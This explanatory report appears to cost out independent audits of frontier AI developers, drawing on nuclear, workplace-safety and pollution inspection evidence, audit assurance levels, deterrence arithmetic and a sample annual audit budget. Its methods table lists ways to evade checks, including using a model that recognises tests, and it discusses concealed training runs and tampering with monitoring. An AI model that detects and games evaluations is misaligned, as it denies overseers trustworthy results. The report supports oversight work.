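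The commission voted in March 2026 for changes that should help cut those hours by 38%, saying reactors' safety performance had improved. It kept two resident inspectors at each plant, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Even before the cut, direct inspection made up only about a tenth of the $7.2 million per reactor that the commission budgets for its work on operating reactors. The rest pays for licensing, research and overheads, which an AI overseer would also have to fund.

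A workplace-safety inspection is far cheaper, at roughly $7,000 on average. That is OSHA's enforcement budget of $243 million (Johnson 2026, *Trump Administration Again Proposes Deep OSHA Budget Cuts*) divided by the 34,682 inspections it conducted in the 2024 financial year (ISHN, *White House opens OSHA budget battle*).

That money seems well spent. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random, and found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. At $7,000 per inspection, that is about $3,000 of public money per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on safety improvements.

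### Delay and leaks

Delaying a model's release can cost a developer much more than an audit does. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, holding it back for 30 days would cost $150 million, and even one day would cost more than most audits. A draft White House order in May 2026 proposed giving the government 90 days to review frontier models. After industry objections, President Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

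Most checks don't require a developer to hold back a model. A reviewer can even re-run safety tests while the developer is still finishing its own. An overseer should therefore reserve mandatory waiting periods for the few irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights.

Charnock and colleagues suggest saving staff time by using standard contracts, so that lawyers don't draft each agreement from scratch, and by having a company liaison coordinate the review.

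The cost of a leak is the hardest to estimate, because a leak is unlikely but could be very expensive. Suppose 500 employees can already access a set of secrets and six evaluators join them. If each person is equally likely to leak, the risk rises by 1.2%. Limiting what evaluators can take away and where they can work next could make the increase smaller. Developers' secrets are also at some risk without evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

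They also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. A more ambitious option is a secure computing environment in which an evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights and the developer can't see the tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

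### Four levels of assurance

The price of an AI audit depends mainly on how much deception it has to withstand. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels and give prices for them "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and price | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice, hidden models, and any deliberate concealment |
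| 2: moderate | Several months or more, $1 million or more | Sloppy work, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
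| 4: very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, the auditor tests one AI system from outside and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. Her report that the main public model is well protected could be correct even if staff use a riskier model internally. A level 1 audit therefore can't distinguish paper compliance from substantive compliance, the distinction an overseer most needs to make. A level 2 audit can, because the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff about how they make decisions.

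Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The White House accord specifies no level, and Desai points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

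The forecast for level 2 has been about half right. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have more time or deeper access than level 1 requires, so developers can evidently accommodate that much. But level 2 also includes checking release decisions, interviewing staff in several departments and examining the company's wider practices. Neither team has published anything that broad, and Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its access.

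Level 3 looks unlikely by early 2027. It requires ongoing access, which METR has at Anthropic, but it also requires that the auditor be able to examine any system or decision and be paid by someone other than the developer. Level 4 depends on tamper-evident records and hardware checks that neither pilot was designed to test.

The prices may be too low for incident investigations. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI agents alone cost roughly $400,000, which is within the price range for an entire level 1 audit. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce costs, but they think overseers may spend the savings on more thorough checks.

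Evaluators are also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

### Where to aim scarce inspections

An overseer who can afford only a few inspections must decide whether to pick the sites herself or draw them at random. A second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the one on auditors, tested what happens when a regulator adds random inspections.

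The state's pollution regulator was inspecting factories about half as often as its rules required. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers gave it the resources to inspect about half of 960 highly polluting factories more often, provided it assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports that these factories were inspected more than twice as often and were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution limits.

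The share of factories meeting the pollution limits rose by only four percentage points, which could be due to chance, and average pollution didn't fall significantly. The regulator could still have presented the doubling of inspections and citations as evidence of success.

The extra random visits mostly found factories moderately over the limit. The regulator largely reserved serious penalties, such as closing a factory, for those at five times the limit or more, and the extra visits found no more of those. Its inspectors had already been concentrating on the likely worst offenders. They visited half of the factories less than once a year, but might visit the dirtiest ten times.

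*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the final version of the study, estimates that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times more than the same number of random inspections would have. This figure comes from simulations of a model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results.

Evidence from American workplaces supports the same conclusion. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

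An AI overseer should aim most checks where a failure would do the most harm or where she has a specific reason for suspicion. Targets might include agents with wide permissions, models close to a danger threshold, and teams that have missed deadlines or been named in a tip.

She should still choose some of her checks at random, for three reasons:

1. A developer can influence the information she uses to choose. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing workplaces by injury rate misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately.
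2. Targeted checks can't show how common problems are elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues could estimate the value of better targeting partly because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random.
3. If she never checks the systems that look safe, staff will learn which ones they can neglect.

There is no good evidence on the best split between targeted and random checks. A reasonable start would be three targeted checks for every random one. If the random checks find nearly as many problems as the targeted ones, the targeting isn't working and needs to change.

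### When a check deters cheating

Whether inspections deter a company that cares only about money depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the company is caught and penalised, *F* the size of the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

For most of the factories in Gujarat, the extra inspections raised *p*, but *F* stayed close to zero because the regulator seldom punished moderate violations. The expected penalty therefore remained small, even if it doubled.

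Suppose an AI developer would gain $20 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't by itself deter the developer, even if it were certain to be caught. The European Commission's maximum fine is 3% of global turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. A chance of more than 3.3% of receiving that fine would be enough to deter the developer.

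That chance combines two steps. If an auditor has a 50% chance of finding the skipped test, and the Commission then has a 10% chance of imposing the full fine, *p* is 5% and the expected penalty is $30 million. Better auditing could at most double that figure, because the auditor already finds half the violations. A regulator more willing to impose fines could raise it up to tenfold. An overseer should ask which step is weaker before spending more on detection.

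She may be able to raise *F* without a new law by publishing what she finds, if customers or investors care about it. But the formula treats a company as a single decision-maker. A manager who skips a test may earn a bonus while the shareholders pay the fine, so penalties also need to reach the manager.

### Why a second look at the same documents adds little

Several weak methods can make a strong audit if they fail for different reasons. If the methods work independently and have catch rates *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the chance that at least one of them catches a violation is

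1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)…(1 − *c*ₙ)

Three methods that catch 30%, 40% and 50% of violations would together catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 79%.

Methods that rely on the same evidence do much worse than the formula predicts. Suppose that in 70% of violations the developer has cleaned up its documents, so no reader could find the problem. In the other 30%, a careful reader has an 80% chance of spotting it. One document review therefore catches 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of violations.

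Suppose a second firm reviews the same documents. Neither firm can catch a problem that the documents don't show, so together they catch 0.3 × (1 − 0.2²), or 29%, rather than the 42% they would catch if their reviews were independent. Adding twenty more firms couldn't raise the total above 30%.

| Methods used | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| One document review | 24% |
| Two reviews of the same documents | 29% |
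| One document review and an independent method that also catches 24% | 42% |

The independent method might be a comparison with the electricity company's meter readings. Used on its own, it is no better than the document review, but adding it to that review gains 18 percentage points, compared with five for a second document review.

An overseer should check where each method's evidence comes from before counting the method as independent. Interviewing a manager who has just reread the policy is close to reviewing the document again, and so is comparing two records that the developer supplied.

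Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of six independent methods wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, together they will flag 26% of honest developers at least once. A single flag should therefore lead to a closer look, not an accusation.

### Methods and the promises they test

The table matches methods to the six kinds of promise that developers make: to test models, apply safeguards, secure weights, monitor internal use, report incidents and pause. The cost bands are estimates for checking one developer for a year, excluding the developer's staff time. Low means less than $250,000, medium means $250,000 to $750,000, and high means more than $750,000.

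| Method | Promises it suits | What it would expose | Access needed | Cost | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | All six, but weakly | Late tests and missing approvals | Policies and records | Low | Write the missing documents |
| Unannounced visits | Security, monitoring | Settings and habits that slip between announced visits | Offices, live settings, staff on duty | Low | Warn staff, or delay the visitor |
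| Re-running tests | Testing, safeguards | Misreported results and filters that fail | The tested model, its tools and a list of every run | Medium | Leave runs off the list, or use a model that recognises tests |
| Comparing records | Testing, monitoring, incidents, pausing | Undeclared models, gaps in logs, and training during a pause | Billing, traffic and computing records | Medium | Mislabel work, or rent chips elsewhere |
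| Interviews and protected reporting | All six | Skipped steps and overruled staff | A full staff list and private meetings | Low | Coach or frighten staff |
| Planted incidents | Monitoring, incidents | Alerts that nobody follows up | Permission from a few senior managers | Low | Tip off the staff who handle alerts |
| Resident evaluators | Security, monitoring, safeguards | Short-lived faults, and problems that nobody thought to ask about | Access like an employee's | High | Narrow the scope, or redact the findings |

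The promise to pause is the hardest to check. Only compute accounting would reliably reveal a large secret training run, and it is still largely unproven. An employee might report the run, but the developer could limit how many people know about it.

Security is hard to check for a different reason. An evaluator can see whether staff share passwords, but she can't tell how well the defences would work against a skilled spy unless somebody attacks them with the developer's permission. Specialist security firms can run these attacks, at extra cost.

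### One invented year

Suppose an overseer has $3 million a year to check one developer, which has 3,000 employees and releases four major models a year. She sets aside $250,000 for a lead auditor, who coordinates the work and writes the report. The table ranks the other purchases. Every cost and catch rate in it is a guess, and the combined figures assume that the methods catch problems independently of one another.

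| Rank | Purchase | Cost | Serious violations caught | Combined | Basis for buying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent choice of auditor, and backchecks on a fifth of her work | $250,000 | None directly | – | Evidence: a field experiment on factory audits |
| 2 | Private interviews and a protected reporting channel | $200,000 | 25% | 25% | Evidence: studies of fraud and workplace complaints |
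| 3 | Comparing claims with operational records | $350,000 | 30% | 48% | Evidence for pollution data, judgment for computing records |
| 4 | Planted incidents | $150,000 | 12% | 54% | Judgment |
| 5 | Four visits on random dates | $200,000 | 12% | 59% | Evidence: studies of restaurants and other kitchens |
| 6 | Re-running a sample of safety tests | $600,000 | 30% | 72% | Mostly judgment: auditing standards and sampling arithmetic |
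| 7 | Two resident evaluators | $1,000,000 | 35% | 82% | Judgment: a few short or recent pilots |

Independent appointment comes first because every other catch rate depends on it.

The remaining purchases are ranked by how much each reduces the chance of missing a violation per dollar. Interviews cut that chance by a quarter for $200,000, while resident evaluators cut it by about a third but cost five times as much. With only $1 million, the overseer could buy the first four items and have $50,000 left for a short report.

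In January, an independent body assigns the auditor, and the developer starts sending her a hash of each day's logs. In February and March, she interviews 40 people chosen partly at random from the full staff list. Their answers help her decide which records to compare in the spring.

The developer has 60 internal systems that use AI agents, and the auditor has time to examine 12. She picks nine because of their permissions or something she heard in an interview, and draws three at random from the other 51. If a fifth of those 51 have a serious fault, she has about a 50% chance of finding at least one of them through the random draw. That chance is poor for one year, but repeating the draw each year for three years would raise it to nearly 90% if the share of faulty systems stayed the same.

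The four visits fall on randomly drawn dates, and she plants 20 fake incidents over the year. She re-runs a sample of the safety tests for each of the four releases while the developer runs its own, so the audit delays a release only if she finds a problem. The resident evaluators work throughout the year, and another organisation rechecks a random fifth of all the results.

If staff time costs the developer about as much as the fees, as GAO's figures for internal controls suggest, the total is around $6 million a year, close to the annual fee for one nuclear reactor. Smaller developers would need a cheaper version, since much of the cost is fixed. GAO found that internal-control rules also cost small companies more relative to their size.

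The ranking is sensitive to the guesses. If re-running tests caught 50% of violations instead of 30%, it would move up to third place, behind interviews and ahead of record comparisons. It could well catch that many at a developer whose main weakness is careless testing. Planted incidents would deserve more money at a developer that tests well but gives its internal agents too much freedom.

Resident evaluators may also deserve to rank higher than seventh. They could compare records, check settings and interview staff, which would make several of the other methods cheaper. The methods would then catch some of the same problems, so the combined catch rate would be lower than 82%, but the total cost would also be lower. If a developer offers this access and a philanthropist will pay for it, as might happen with a voluntary pilot, the overseer should accept it without waiting to buy the cheaper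 methods first.

She can replace some of the guesses with data by recording which method first found each problem, what it cost, and which other methods missed the problem when used on the same system. One developer will probably have too few violations for her to measure the catch rates well. If several overseers recorded their findings in the same way and shared them, they could start to reorder the list based on evidence within a few years.
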